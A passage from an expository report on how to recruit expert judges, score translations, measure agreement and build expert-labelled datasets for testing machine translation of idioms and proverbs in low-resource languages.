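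| Professional translation skill | The English idiom suits a modern conversation but not a historical novel in which Cao Cao appears |
| Specialist knowledge of proverbs or local custom | Who Cao Cao was, and whether the writer is also alluding to stories about him |

Qualified judges can be hard to find even for large languages. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) had no second qualified judge for German to Chinese. WMT (2026) dropped English to Korean from its test of automatic metrics because the organisers could not obtain human evaluations.

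Low-resource languages have fewer candidates, and the knowledge is often spread among several people. An elder who knows hundreds of proverbs may not read English, while a bilingual graduate may have grown up in a city speaking mostly the national language. Translators may also have little paid work through which to gain experience.

One way around the shortage is to have judges who know only the target language compare each translation with a reference. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) notes that such judges are much easier to find, but that the method depends on good references. If a reference mistranslates an idiom, a judge who cannot read the source cannot detect the error.

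Researchers also use the word "expert" for people with very different qualifications. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), the 35 experts are native Russian speakers with advanced English and substantial experience as professional translators, who passed an editing test and an interview. The study's 82 "assessors" passed an English test but needed no translation experience. For the Soviet film lines, Zamaraeva and colleagues had one judge per target language. The judge for English was a native Russian speaker with near-native English who had worked as a professional translator. That background covers most of the four kinds of knowledge, but the judge had also approved the reference translations, so the judgements were not fully independent of them.

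### Professionals, students and crowd workers

The best-known comparison of judges predates the wide use of large language models for translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score human and machine translations of news from WMT's 2020 test on a scale of 0 to 6. One of the German versions was a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible.

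| English to German | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals rated the reworded version above all seven machine systems, while the crowd workers rated it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. This preference is a human form of literality bias, and it would lead them to underrate good translations of idioms. But in WMT's own evaluation, a mix of researchers and translators had also marked the reworded version down, ranking it last of the ten. WMT has since given priority to professional translators, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine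 Translation Quality* (2025).

Zhang, Zhao and Eger found a similar gap between students and professionals judging literary translations. They compared published human translations with the output of leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepL. When giving each translation an overall score from 0 to 6, professionals rated the human version above all the machine versions for 94.4% of passages, but students did so for only 42.5%. When students did the easier task of picking the best and worst of four or five translations shown together, their figure rose to 82.1%, which closed much of the gap.

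This test treats a published human translation as the better one, which is reasonable for literature but will not be true of every passage. The professionals' sample was also smaller and covered only three of the four language pairs.

Time may matter as much as training. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new groups, in-house evaluators and professional translators, judge English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test. The in-house evaluators used the same method as WMT's annotators, while the professional translators used a more detailed one.

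| Judges | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators weren't required to have a degree or translation experience, yet they marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. Popov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the choice of annotators. However, the in-house group also took over four times as long and had guidelines with extra examples of Russian errors, so the study doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The higher count also doesn't prove that every marked error was real, although the 34 seconds that WMT's annotators took is hardly enough time to look up an unfamiliar idiom.

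Untrained native speakers may rate translations differently from specialists. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguist and a native researcher agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.67 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement involving the third judge, an untrained native speaker, was only 0.13. The paper attributes this to non-experts interpreting rating scales differently. That is plausible, but the two specialists may also share assumptions that ordinary speakers do not, and we cannot tell from the agreement scores who was right.

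The judges' own culture matters too. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, which used Chinese and Japanese judges, reports substantial disagreement linked to native culture and expertise. It gives the example of *bùyī*, literally "coarse clothes", which in ancient China meant ordinary people and suggested a modest life. A Chinese judge is more likely to notice if a translation loses that sense, while a Japanese judge can better judge whether the Japanese sounds natural.

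Ordinary readers can instead judge whether they enjoy a translation. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare human and AI translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels into English. The readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. But after reading long excerpts, they identified the AI version only 17 times out of 30, and they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. Judges should therefore not be told who or what produced a translation. They also need the source text, because a mistranslated idiom can still read well.

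### Who volunteers, and who is missed

Recruiting online is cheap, but it may miss the people who know a language best. Vico and Libovický (2026) used social media and word of mouth to find volunteers for *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, a study of an endangered language of northwestern Italy. Each volunteer could translate an Italian sentence from FLORES+ into Piedmontese, spelling it however felt natural, and then review someone else's translation. The 200 responses included 145 usable translations.

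Most respondents were between 20 and 30 years old. Older people are more likely to speak Piedmontese, but the questionnaire did not reach them. Most respondents rated their own Piedmontese as good or perfect, though few called it their native language. To protect anonymity, the researchers did not track respondents across sessions, so nobody knows how many people took part or whether one prolific person shaped the results. They also did not record which variety of Piedmontese each person used.

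These choices suited the study's purpose, which was to collect the language as people write it. The respondents disagreed even about spelling. About 54% thought Piedmontese had a standard grammar (the questionnaire used "grammar" and "orthography" interchangeably), but only 11% thought people used it when writing. An expert who enforced a standard would have removed the variation the researchers wanted to study.

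The same recruitment would be a poor way to collect or judge proverbs. Young volunteers might reject a genuine proverb because they had never heard it, or accept a literal translation from Italian because Italian is their main language. A team studying idioms would also need to visit older speakers, perhaps with a younger bilingual person to write down and translate what they said. Other participants reviewed 102 of the 145 translations, but the researchers used the reviews only to remove bad entries, not to measure quality.

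### Three ways to score a translation

| Method | What the judge does | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Gives each passage one number, for example from 0 to 6 | The number |
| MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) | Marks each error, names its type and rates its severity | The total weight of the errors |
| ESA (Error Span Annotation) | Marks errors as major or minor without detailed types, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | The score from 0 to 100 |

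In the version of MQM used by Freitag and colleagues, most major errors add 5 penalty points and most minor ones add 1. A French translation of the sentence about the man who left the farm to his sister would get 5 points if it said that he kicked a pail but was otherwise fluent. A translation with the right idiom and five clumsy phrases would get the same score, although its readers would know that the man had died.

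ESA is a compromise between the other two methods. *Error Span Annotation* argues that MQM is slow and needs experts, who may be scarce for low-resource languages, while an overall score is quick but less reliable. In ESA, judges have to mark the errors first, which makes them look closely before choosing a number. Kocmi and colleagues used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people judged at WMT in 2025. In 2026, WMT planned a version that shows the judge three translations at once.

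Researchers disagree about which method is best, partly because they have tested different texts and judges. Freitag and colleagues favour MQM, arguing that a judge who has to point to an error is less likely to penalise a translation just for being non-literal. Their evidence comes from news articles and professional translators.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger consider MQM inadequate for literature. Their student judges found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, yet these still had weaker wording or style than the human ones. Professional translators also objected to counting errors, because they sometimes leave something out or change a meaning slightly on purpose. But only students used MQM in this study, so the study does not show how well it works with professionals. Popov and colleagues raise the practical objection that the full MQM scheme has about 200 subcategories, some in unexpected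 places, such as "unjustified euphemism" under mistranslation.

All three methods have the same weakness for idioms when judges apply them to a whole passage, since the idiom is only a small part of what they are scoring. It makes more sense to have them score the idiom separately, using levels with clear definitions. *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026) uses a suitable scale, though for whole posts:

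- 0: severe loss of meaning or cultural intent
- 1: partly understandable, but culturally ineffective
- 2: generally effective, with some weakness in style or cultural fit
- 3: highly effective

Marking errors still helps show why a translation got a low score. Zamaraeva and colleagues combined the two ideas by having a language model count errors only in the famous film lines. They told the model not to count a different rendering as an error if it kept the meaning, tone, humour and register. Human judges could follow the same rule. Choosing the best and worst of several translations suits less experienced judges, but it does not show whether the best one is good enough to use.

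### Measuring agreement

Two judges who each accept most translations will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The example below uses invented verdicts on five French translations of "He kicked the bucket", meaning "He died". The first three translations are French idioms for dying.

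| French version | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| *Il a cassé sa pipe* ("he broke his pipe") | Accept | Accept |
| *Il a passé l'arme à gauche* ("he passed the weapon to the left") | Accept | Accept |
| *Il a avalé son bulletin de naissance* ("he swallowed his birth certificate") | Accept | Accept |
| *Il a donné un coup de pied dans le seau* ("he kicked the pail") | Reject | Reject |
| *Il est mort* ("he died") | Accept | Reject |

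The judges disagree on one translation out of five, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Together they gave ten verdicts, seven "accept" and three "reject". The probability that two of these verdicts drawn at random would differ is 2 × 7 × 3 ÷ (10 × 9), or about 0.47. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.57.

Now suppose the fourth translation had been another good idiom and both judges had accepted it. They would still agree on four translations out of five, but nine of the ten verdicts would be "accept". Expected disagreement would fall to 2 × 9 × 1 ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.20, and alpha would fall to 0. The judges would be just as careful as before, but the test would contain too few bad translations to show whether they can recognise one.

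For scores on a scale, alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. One common version squares the difference between the two scores, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3.

A plain percentage of agreement can therefore be misleading. In *CULTURE-CMT* (2026), bilingual experts judged translations of Chinese and English social media posts in two separate rounds, and the rounds agreed 82.46% of the time on whether a translation was effective. That would be a good result if half the translations were effective, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement. But if nine in ten were effective, chance would produce 82%, and the result would be almost worthless.

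Agreement figures corrected for chance also depend on the coefficient used. For the marketing emails in *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren and colleagues report an alpha of 0.40 for idioms, 0.31 for puns and 0.38 for holidays. On the same ratings, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.11 for idioms and 0.41 for holidays. By alpha, the raters agreed about equally well on idioms and holidays, but by AC1 they agreed much less on idioms. A study should therefore name its coefficient and publish the individual ratings, so that others can calculate other coefficients.

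*CoPiT* (2026) reports alphas of 0.62 to 0.64 for ratings of how well translations involving Mongolian in its traditional script kept the meaning. These are higher than the alpha for idioms in the emails, but *CoPiT*'s test had only 12 sentences.

High agreement does not prove that judges are right. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used four language models as judges because people with the necessary bilingual and literary expertise are scarce and expensive, and it treated agreement among the models as evidence that their scores were reliable. But models that share a bias toward literal wording would also agree with one another. Low agreement between groups can be hard to interpret too. In the study by Zhang, Zhao and Eger, students' overall scores agreed with professionals' about as closely as with other students', yet the two groups differed greatly in how often they preferred the human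 translation.

### Why judges disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to test for. Researchers can show a judge the same translation twice, some days apart, or include a few obviously wrong ones. Ferstler and colleagues recorded how long people spent reading, and replaced two readers who read too fast and wrote too little. In Riley, Deutsch and colleagues' *MQM Re-Annotation*, an annotator reviews and edits earlier error marks. This can catch oversights, but the earlier marks may also influence the annotator.

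Some judges are stricter than others. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals similar amounts of Chinese-to-English work, and their average error scores ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient to 6.27 for the strictest. Judges who differ in strictness may still agree on which of two translations is better. Having the same people judge every system's version of a passage keeps differences in strictness from favouring one system.

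If judges disagree because of region or age, agreement should be high within each group and low between groups, as when speakers from one valley all accept a proverb and speakers from the next all reject it. Careless mistakes would lower agreement within groups as well. Researchers can make this comparison only if they record each judge's region and age and have several judges from each group. There is little direct evidence on how region or age affects judgements of translated idioms, and the Piedmontese data cannot provide it because the researchers did not record the variety of Piedmontese.

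Experts can also disagree because their tastes differ. The two judges of *Il est mort* may both know that it has the right meaning, but one accepts it for that reason and the other rejects it because the comic tone is gone. Clearer instructions would settle this if the dispute is over whether tone counts, but not if it is over whether a particular joke is funny. Freitag and colleagues let judges mark a purely personal objection as "neutral", which does not lower the score.

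### One agreed label or all of them?

Researchers usually reduce several judgements to one. In *CULTURE-CMT*, three further experts settled the cases on which the two rounds differed. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which covers the ancient Greek of the physician Galen, at least two experts marked each passage and then met until they agreed on every error. The MENT team had its raters redo 22.2% of the sets of scores.

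The case for a single label is strongest when the question has a factual answer. If one judge has never heard an idiom and another can show how people use it, averaging their answers would preserve the first judge's mistake, while discussion can correct it. A single label is also easier to use in a program that checks thousands of translations, because the program has to count each one as right or wrong.

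An agreed label can hide whose opinion prevailed. If four of five judges come from the capital, a majority vote will reject an idiom known only in the fifth judge's region. If the judges meet to agree on a label, the others may defer to the most senior person. A vote also gives the same label to a translation that three of five judges accept and one that all five accept, although the first would confuse or annoy far more readers. Recording each judge's label preserves these differences, which can't be recovered from a majority label, and still lets anyone calculate the majority later.

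Keeping every label has drawbacks. The share of judges who accept a translation means little with only two or three judges, so each item needs more of them, which is hard where judges are scarce. In a small community, a judge's village, age and profession may also be enough to identify them. Researchers still have to remove careless answers, and if they are too quick to call an unusual answer careless, they will remove the minority view too.

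A dataset can combine the two approaches by treating meaning and wording separately. Judges can discuss what an idiom means until they agree, recording more than one meaning where regions differ. When they rate whether a translation sounds natural or keeps the joke, the dataset can store each judge's score and relevant background, along with an average for those who need a single number.

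## What must an expert-labelled dataset contain?

For each expression, a useful dataset should have sentences that use it, a gloss, several good translations, some known bad ones, and scores from people whose backgrounds are on record. No public dataset seems to have all of this for a low-resource language. A dataset may also need several hundred expressions in each language to show that one good system is better than another. MIDI, the 18-language idiom dataset, has about 100 for most of its languages.

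### Existing collections

*A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (Flor, Liu and Feldman, 2025) lists 53 datasets. Psycholinguists made 16 of them to study how people process idioms. They asked speakers to rate each idiom on qualities such as how familiar it is, whether it could also be meant literally, and at what age people learn it. Computational linguists made the other 37, mostly to train or test programs that detect, classify or paraphrase idioms. The two groups have worked almost entirely apart.

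Few of the survey's 53 datasets include translations. IMIL (2018) has translations of 2,208 English idioms into seven Indian languages and about 250,000 sentences containing idioms. A German and English dataset from the same year has 3,000 sentence pairs. PETCI (2022) has almost 30,000 English translations of 4,310 Chinese idioms, and a Persian dataset from 2024 has English translations of 316 idioms in sentences written by a language model. According to the survey's descriptions, none of the 53 combines full sentences, translations, a low-resource language and human scores of translation quality.

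Most multilingual collections also do not match idioms across languages, according to *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (2026). *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) gathered idiom data for ten language pairs, using only sources that give reference translations or meanings. Its low-resource group contains only Persian to English and Hindi to English, though Hindi has a lot of digital text.

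*Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* comes closer to combining all four. Three native speakers scored 1,000 English translations of sentences containing idioms, without knowing which of the ten systems had produced each one. But they scored only 100 translations per system, too few to distinguish systems of similar quality.

### Jawaher: proverbs translated by professionals

*A Multidialectal Dataset of Arabic Proverbs for LLM Benchmarking* (Magdy, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most careful attempts to have experts produce such data. The dataset, Jawaher, contains 10,037 proverbs from 20 varieties of Arabic. Four native speakers collected the proverbs from public websites and checked where each came from, and three linguists corrected errors. A professional translator then put some of the proverbs and explanations into English, and two others revised the translations.

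| English translation | Proverbs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent English expression | 1,289 |
| Paraphrase of the meaning | 840 |
| Literal translation | 2,205 |
| None | 5,703 |

The translators translated a proverb literally when they had no English equivalent. Each translated proverb apparently has only one kind of translation, since the first three numbers add up to the total of 4,334. Researchers therefore cannot use Jawaher to test whether a scoring program scores a literal translation higher than an idiomatic one of the same proverb. Coverage is also uneven, since 314 of the 1,018 Egyptian proverbs have an English equivalent but only 45 of the 1,723 Syrian ones do.

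Some of the English equivalents are excellent, such as "casting pearls before swine" for a Moroccan proverb that is roughly "What do donkeys know about ginger?" Others are doubtful. An Iraqi proverb is about someone who learns cupping, an old medical treatment, on the heads of orphans. Jawaher explains that it refers to a person who experiments recklessly at the expense of the weak or poor, but gives the equivalent as "A burnt child dreads the fire", which is about learning from a painful experience. Two rounds of professional revision missed the mismatch, although comparing the equivalent with the explanation could have revealed it.

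### Choosing the expressions

The expressions should come from the people who use them. If a team translates a list of English idioms, the dataset will test whether a system knows English idioms, as FLORES+ mostly does. Collecting expressions from websites only partly solves this problem. The largest group of proverbs in Jawaher is Syrian, although its four collectors came from Egypt, Mauritania and Morocco. They consulted Syrian speakers, but a website can still list sayings that few people now use. For WISDOM, Chafik and colleagues had native speakers confirm that each proverb was conventional in its language or dialect.

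A dataset of only famous idioms will make systems look better than they are. For their Turkish benchmark, Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin therefore chose idioms from different frequency ranges in a large collection of web text. The most common one occurred 7,900 times per million sentences, while about 30% of the 200 idioms did not occur at all. Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than guessing on the idioms absent from the text.

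In a smaller language, counting how often idioms appear in written text may miss some that people know well. Santamaría Montesinos, Buján and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Machine Translation of Idioms*, found the Galician idiom *outra vaca no millo* ("another cow in the cornfield") only six times in a major collection of Galician text, although they regard it as culturally significant. They had native-speaker linguists add back well-known idioms that people seldom write.

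A dataset should record how often an expression appears in text and how familiar it is to speakers. Frequency suggests how likely a model is to have learned the expression, and familiarity suggests how many people would notice a mistake. Psycholinguists have long collected familiarity ratings, and MIDI includes them on a scale from 1 to 5. But Almheiri and colleagues have not yet reported how closely their raters agreed, and they warn that the ratings may be noisy.

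Each expression also needs a label for its dialect. Jawaher has six versions of a proverb about savings that disappear in an instant. In Algeria, a camel eats in one bite what an ant collects in a year. In Egypt, the camel takes the ant's store in its hoof, and in Qatar, a bird replaces the ant. If a dataset contained only the Egyptian version, a program could mark a correct Qatari translation as wrong. Standard spelling can also erase local forms, so WISDOM keeps each proverb as it is spelled in its source.

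A label for register, meaning how formal the expression is, helps judges reject a translation that would be out of place, such as a joke in a letter of condolence. Flor and colleagues found that the creators of existing datasets have paid little attention to register.

### Contexts and glosses

Without context, a test can show only whether a system knows an idiom's usual meaning. The sentences in the Turkish benchmark sound like informal speech. Each makes clear from the text alone that the idiom is figurative, and none contains a second idiom, so researchers can tell which expression caused an error. Real conversation doesn't always meet these conditions, and text from it may already be online, where a model could have learned it. A dataset could include both newly written sentences and, with the speakers' permission, excerpts from recorded conversations.

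Where possible, each idiom also needs a sentence that uses the same words literally. Without such sentences, a system that always chose the figurative meaning would get a perfect score. Some idioms, including all 100 of MIDI's Vietnamese idioms, have no plausible literal use. The dataset should include a label for these instead of leaving the field blank.

The gloss gives everyone who works on the dataset the same understanding of the expression. It should leave out the expression's image, as in WISDOM. For the proverb about the ant and the camel, a gloss might be "small savings built up over a long time can be lost at once". Researchers can also give the gloss to a model to find out why it failed.

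### Good and bad translations

The dataset should contain several reference translations for each expression, because a program that has only one to compare against may reject a correct paraphrase. PETCI has an average of about seven English translations per Chinese idiom, so collecting several is feasible. Many other datasets have only one. In *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, for example, annotators supplied an equivalent proverb in their own language when they could, and that proverb served as the reference.

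Equivalents also differ in how closely they match. *G-IdiomAlign* contains 18,785 pairs of idioms in nine languages, and a sample of them was graded 0, 1 or 2 as a quality check. People checked the Chinese and English pairs, and language models graded the rest. On average, 68.5% of pairs passed a strict test of equivalence and 92.3% passed a lenient one, so about a quarter of the pairs appear to be only partial matches. These were more common between distant languages, such as German and Japanese. A dataset without grades would treat these partial matches as full equivalents. Grading might also have exposed the problem with Jawaher's "burnt child".

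Translations that experts have rejected can be used to test the scoring. If a program or a judge gives one of them a high score, its other scores are suspect. The most useful bad translation is usually a literal one that reads well. For example, the Spanish idiom *estar en las nubes* ("to be in the clouds") means to be distracted. The Galician equivalent is *estar nas verzas* ("to be among the cabbages"), and the tempting mistake is the literal *estar nas nubes*.

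Marmonier and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset, in any language, that systematically paired literal and idiomatic translations of sentences containing idioms. Their 163 examples are all translated from English. Experts should still judge each literal translation, since some work well.

### People and scores

The dataset should record who supplied, translated and judged each item. For *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, the annotators for Chinese, Indonesian and Bengali were native speakers, but those for German were proficient non-native speakers. Anyone trying to explain unusually good or bad model results in German would need to know that. In the evaluation for *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, the untrained speaker's ratings hardly matched the linguist's. Readers could not have seen why from an average reported without the judges' backgrounds.

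Several judges should score each translation, and the dataset should keep their scores for meaning and wording separate. When two experts scored translations of Jawaher proverbs, GPT-4o averaged 4.81 out of 5 for idiomatic wording but only 3.04 for accuracy, where a 3 meant that a translation conveyed the general meaning but missed some nuance or cultural context. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had a wider gap, with averages of 4.44 and 2.06. The open models often wrote idiomatic English expressions that did not match the proverb's meaning. The Urdu study combined scores for accuracy, fluency and cultural equivalence into one average. The literal translation about a cumin seed in a camel's mouth got 4 for fluency and 1 for accuracy, so its average would be at least 2 whatever its score for cultural equivalence.

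### A sample record

The table shows a possible complete record for a Yoruba idiom from MIDI. MIDI includes a figurative sentence for every idiom, but the figurative context in the table is an illustration rather than MIDI's own sentence. Scores run from 0 to 3, and grades of equivalence from 0 to 2.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | *eja n bakan?* ("fish or crab?") | Published |
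| Language | Yoruba | Published |
| Gloss | "is it positive or negative" | Published in English and Yoruba |
| Figurative context | A woman comes home with her exam results. Her brother asks, "*Eja n bakan?*" | Illustrative |
| Literal counterpart | *se eja n bakan lo fe lori ounje re?* ("do you want fish or crab with your food?") | Yoruba published, English illustrative |
| Good translations of the figurative use | "Good news or bad?", "So, did it go well?" | Illustrative |
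| Bad translation of the figurative use | "Fish or crab?" | Illustrative |
| Bad translation of the literal use | "Do you want good news or bad with your food?" | Illustrative |
| Closest English idiom | "Thumbs up or thumbs down?", grade 1, because it sounds more like a request for an opinion | Illustrative |
| Dialect and register | Ibadan, informal | Illustrative |
| Frequency | 3 uses per million sentences | Illustrative |
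| Familiarity | 4.6 out of 5, from ten speakers | Illustrative |
| Source and permission | A speaker in Ibadan, who agreed to research use | Illustrative |
| Judges | A: retired teacher, 61, Ibadan. B: translator, 38, Lagos. C: student, 23, Abeokuta. All are native Yoruba speakers fluent in English | Illustrative |
| Scores for "Good news or bad?" | Meaning 3, 3, 3. Wording 3, 2, 3 | Illustrative |
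| Scores for "Fish or crab?" | Meaning 0, 0, 1. Wording 1, 2, 0 | Illustrative |

The scores apply only to the figurative context, since "Fish or crab?" would be a good translation if the brother were cooking dinner. The published spelling lacks the accents and dots that Yoruba uses to mark tones and distinguish some sounds. A record could keep that spelling, since many people type this way, and add a fully marked form for speech software and learners.

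### How many expressions?

Suppose that a system mistranslates 28 of 100 idioms, the same rate that Yang and colleagues found for GPT-4 in Chinese. The true rate for all idioms of that kind could be higher or lower, because another 100 idioms would give a somewhat different result. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of idioms. With p = 0.28 and n = 100, the margin is 0.088, or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 19% and 37%.

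| Idioms | Margin at a 28% error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many idioms. The formula assumes a random sample, so it does not cover mistakes in choosing the idioms or judging the translations. The margin for each group must be calculated from the number of idioms in that group. Magdy and colleagues sampled ten proverbs from each variety of Arabic for their evaluation, 200 in total. That is enough for a rough overall result, but at this error rate the margin for a single variety would be around 28 points.

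Comparing two systems takes more idioms than measuring one. Suppose one system has an error rate of 28% and the other 20%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If each system translates a different random set of idioms, the number needed per system is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.08² = 443

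The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.08 is the difference between the two error rates.

Having both systems translate the same idioms usually reduces this number, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Only the idioms that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart. Suppose both systems fail on 14% of the idioms. Then the first system alone fails on another 14% and the second alone on another 6%, so they differ on 20%. The number needed becomes:

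n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.08²) ÷ 0.08² = 237

If their failures were unrelated, the systems would differ on 36.8% of the idioms, and the formula would again give 443.

A dataset needs many different idioms, and extra sentences for the same idiom can't replace them. A model that does not know an idiom will probably fail on most sentences that contain it. The Galician dataset has up to 100 machine-written sentences for each idiom but only 66 idioms, so as a test of how well a system knows Galician idioms in general, it is closer to 66 items than to several thousand.

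### More expressions or more judges?

A project that can afford 300 judgements of a system's translations could have one judge score 300 expressions or three judges score 100. Scoring more expressions usually gives a more reliable average, because expressions differ so much in difficulty. Extra judges reduce the effect of one person's opinion, but they cannot show how the system would do on other expressions.

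Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between expressions, and k the number of judges per expression. For a fixed total number of judgements, the variance of the average score (its standard error squared) is proportional to:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives 1 with one judge and 2 with three, so the 100 expressions with three judges each would be only as informative as 150 expressions with one judge each. The formula assumes that judges' individual errors cancel out. In the marketing emails of *Be My Cheese?*, phrases varied much more than raters did, which also favours adding phrases rather than raters.

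*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings of translations. Scoring a given number of documents once produced more stable rankings of systems than scoring half as many documents twice.

Some tests, however, need more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that extra ratings per item helped most when measuring the average distance between a model's scores and people's, while extra items helped most when counting how many items each model won. A study of how many speakers would accept a translation also needs many judges per item.

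One judge's habits can affect hundreds of items too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined ratings of toxic and unsafe text. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Recruiting that many raters is unrealistic for most low-resource languages, and idiom translation may need fewer, but the results show that relying on one judge is risky.

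New expressions also cost more than new judgements, because someone has to collect, explain and translate them. If the budget is fixed, the best number of judges per expression is approximately:

k = √((cost of a new record ÷ cost of a judgement) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

If a record takes an hour to make, a judgement takes six minutes and ρ is 0.5, the best number of judges is √10, or about three. If the judges have to score two systems, each extra judge adds twice as much time, and the best number falls to about two. A third judge may still be worthwhile for checking agreement.

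### Keeping the test out of training data

Leakage happens when test material ends up in a model's training data. It is a problem when that data includes the test sentences and their answers, or when developers have trained the model on the particular idioms in the test. Idioms that appear in ordinary training text are not a problem, because the model learns some of the language from them, as a human translator would.

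The Galician project shows how misleading the result can be. Santamaría Montesinos and colleagues trained two versions of a small translation system, one of them with extra sentences for the 66 idioms. On the idiom test, people preferred that version's output in 90.3% of cases and the other version's in 0.9%. But the improvement did not extend to idioms missing from the extra data. This training was legitimate because its aim was to improve translation. However, a developer who trained a model on a published test could get an equally impressive score without the model getting any better at other idioms.

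Newly written sentences prevent leakage into training data only temporarily. Almheiri and colleagues wrote theirs for MIDI for this purpose, but MIDI and WISDOM are both now online, where companies can collect them for training. Jawaher's proverbs came from public websites. Marmonier and colleagues planned to protect their dataset with a password, which should keep out web crawlers, but their licence lets anyone who has the data repost it without a password.

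It is safer to publish part of the dataset and keep the rest private, with different idioms in each part. The Galician results show that hiding only the sentences would not be enough. If the two parts are equally difficult and a new model does much better on the public one, leakage is a likely cause. Running the private test on a commercial service gives the AI company a copy, so the organisers should check what the company may do with text sent to its models. The organisers will also need to add new idioms from time to time.

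### Consent, ownership and cost

MIDI has one of the fuller statements on consent and pay. Its annotators gave informed consent for researchers to use and distribute their work, and received either co-authorship or "fair compensation", though the statement gives no amounts. Co-authorship can help a researcher's career, but it does little for a farmer who supplies proverbs. The three students who judged the Urdu translations were volunteers. Unpaid work can be reasonable in a small student project, but people who make a dataset that companies will use to improve their products should be paid.

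Ownership is harder to settle. Publishers may hold rights to the dictionaries that researchers take idioms from. Kim and colleagues did not release their Turkish idiom data because of copyright concerns, so other teams cannot check or reuse it. Magdy and colleagues note that Jawaher's proverbs are public and contain no personal information, which addresses privacy but does not show that the communities that use the proverbs agreed to their inclusion.

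Asking individual contributors is not always enough, because a proverb may belong to a whole community. Some sayings may be meant only for a ceremony, a family or a particular group. Before collecting starts, the researchers and a body that speakers trust, such as a language institute or a council of elders, should agree on several points:

- which expressions the researchers may record and publish
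- whether companies may use the data, and whether they may train models on it
- how contributors will be named, if they want to be
- who can have an item removed, and until when
- what the community will receive, such as recordings or a printed collection

The terms need to be clear before publication, because nobody can reliably recall copies of an open dataset.

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of a complete record like the Yoruba one, but the hours can be roughly estimated. At an hour each, 237 records would take 237 hours to make. Having three judges score two systems' translations would require 1,422 judgements. The in-house evaluators studied by Popov and colleagues took a median of 2.5 minutes per passage and the professional translators 6.3 minutes, so the judging would take between 59 and 149 hours. A budget would also have to cover travel, training, payments to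 speakers and time to settle disagreements. If projects published their hours and rates, it would be much easier for others to plan a budget and for contributors to know what fair pay is.

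## Can language models help to build the datasets that test them?

Language models can save people time by finding likely expressions in text and writing first drafts. They are less reliable at recalling idioms, telling real idioms from invented ones, and detecting what a translation has lost. They also tend to help least in the languages where experts are scarcest. A model that both writes a translation test and scores the answers tends to rank itself first, and this bias is strongest when it writes in a low-resource language.

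Language models are attractive for building these datasets because they can write a thousand sentences in less time than it takes to recruit one qualified speaker. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) lists the cost of annotation and the difficulty of finding native speakers among the main obstacles to such work.

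### Finding expressions

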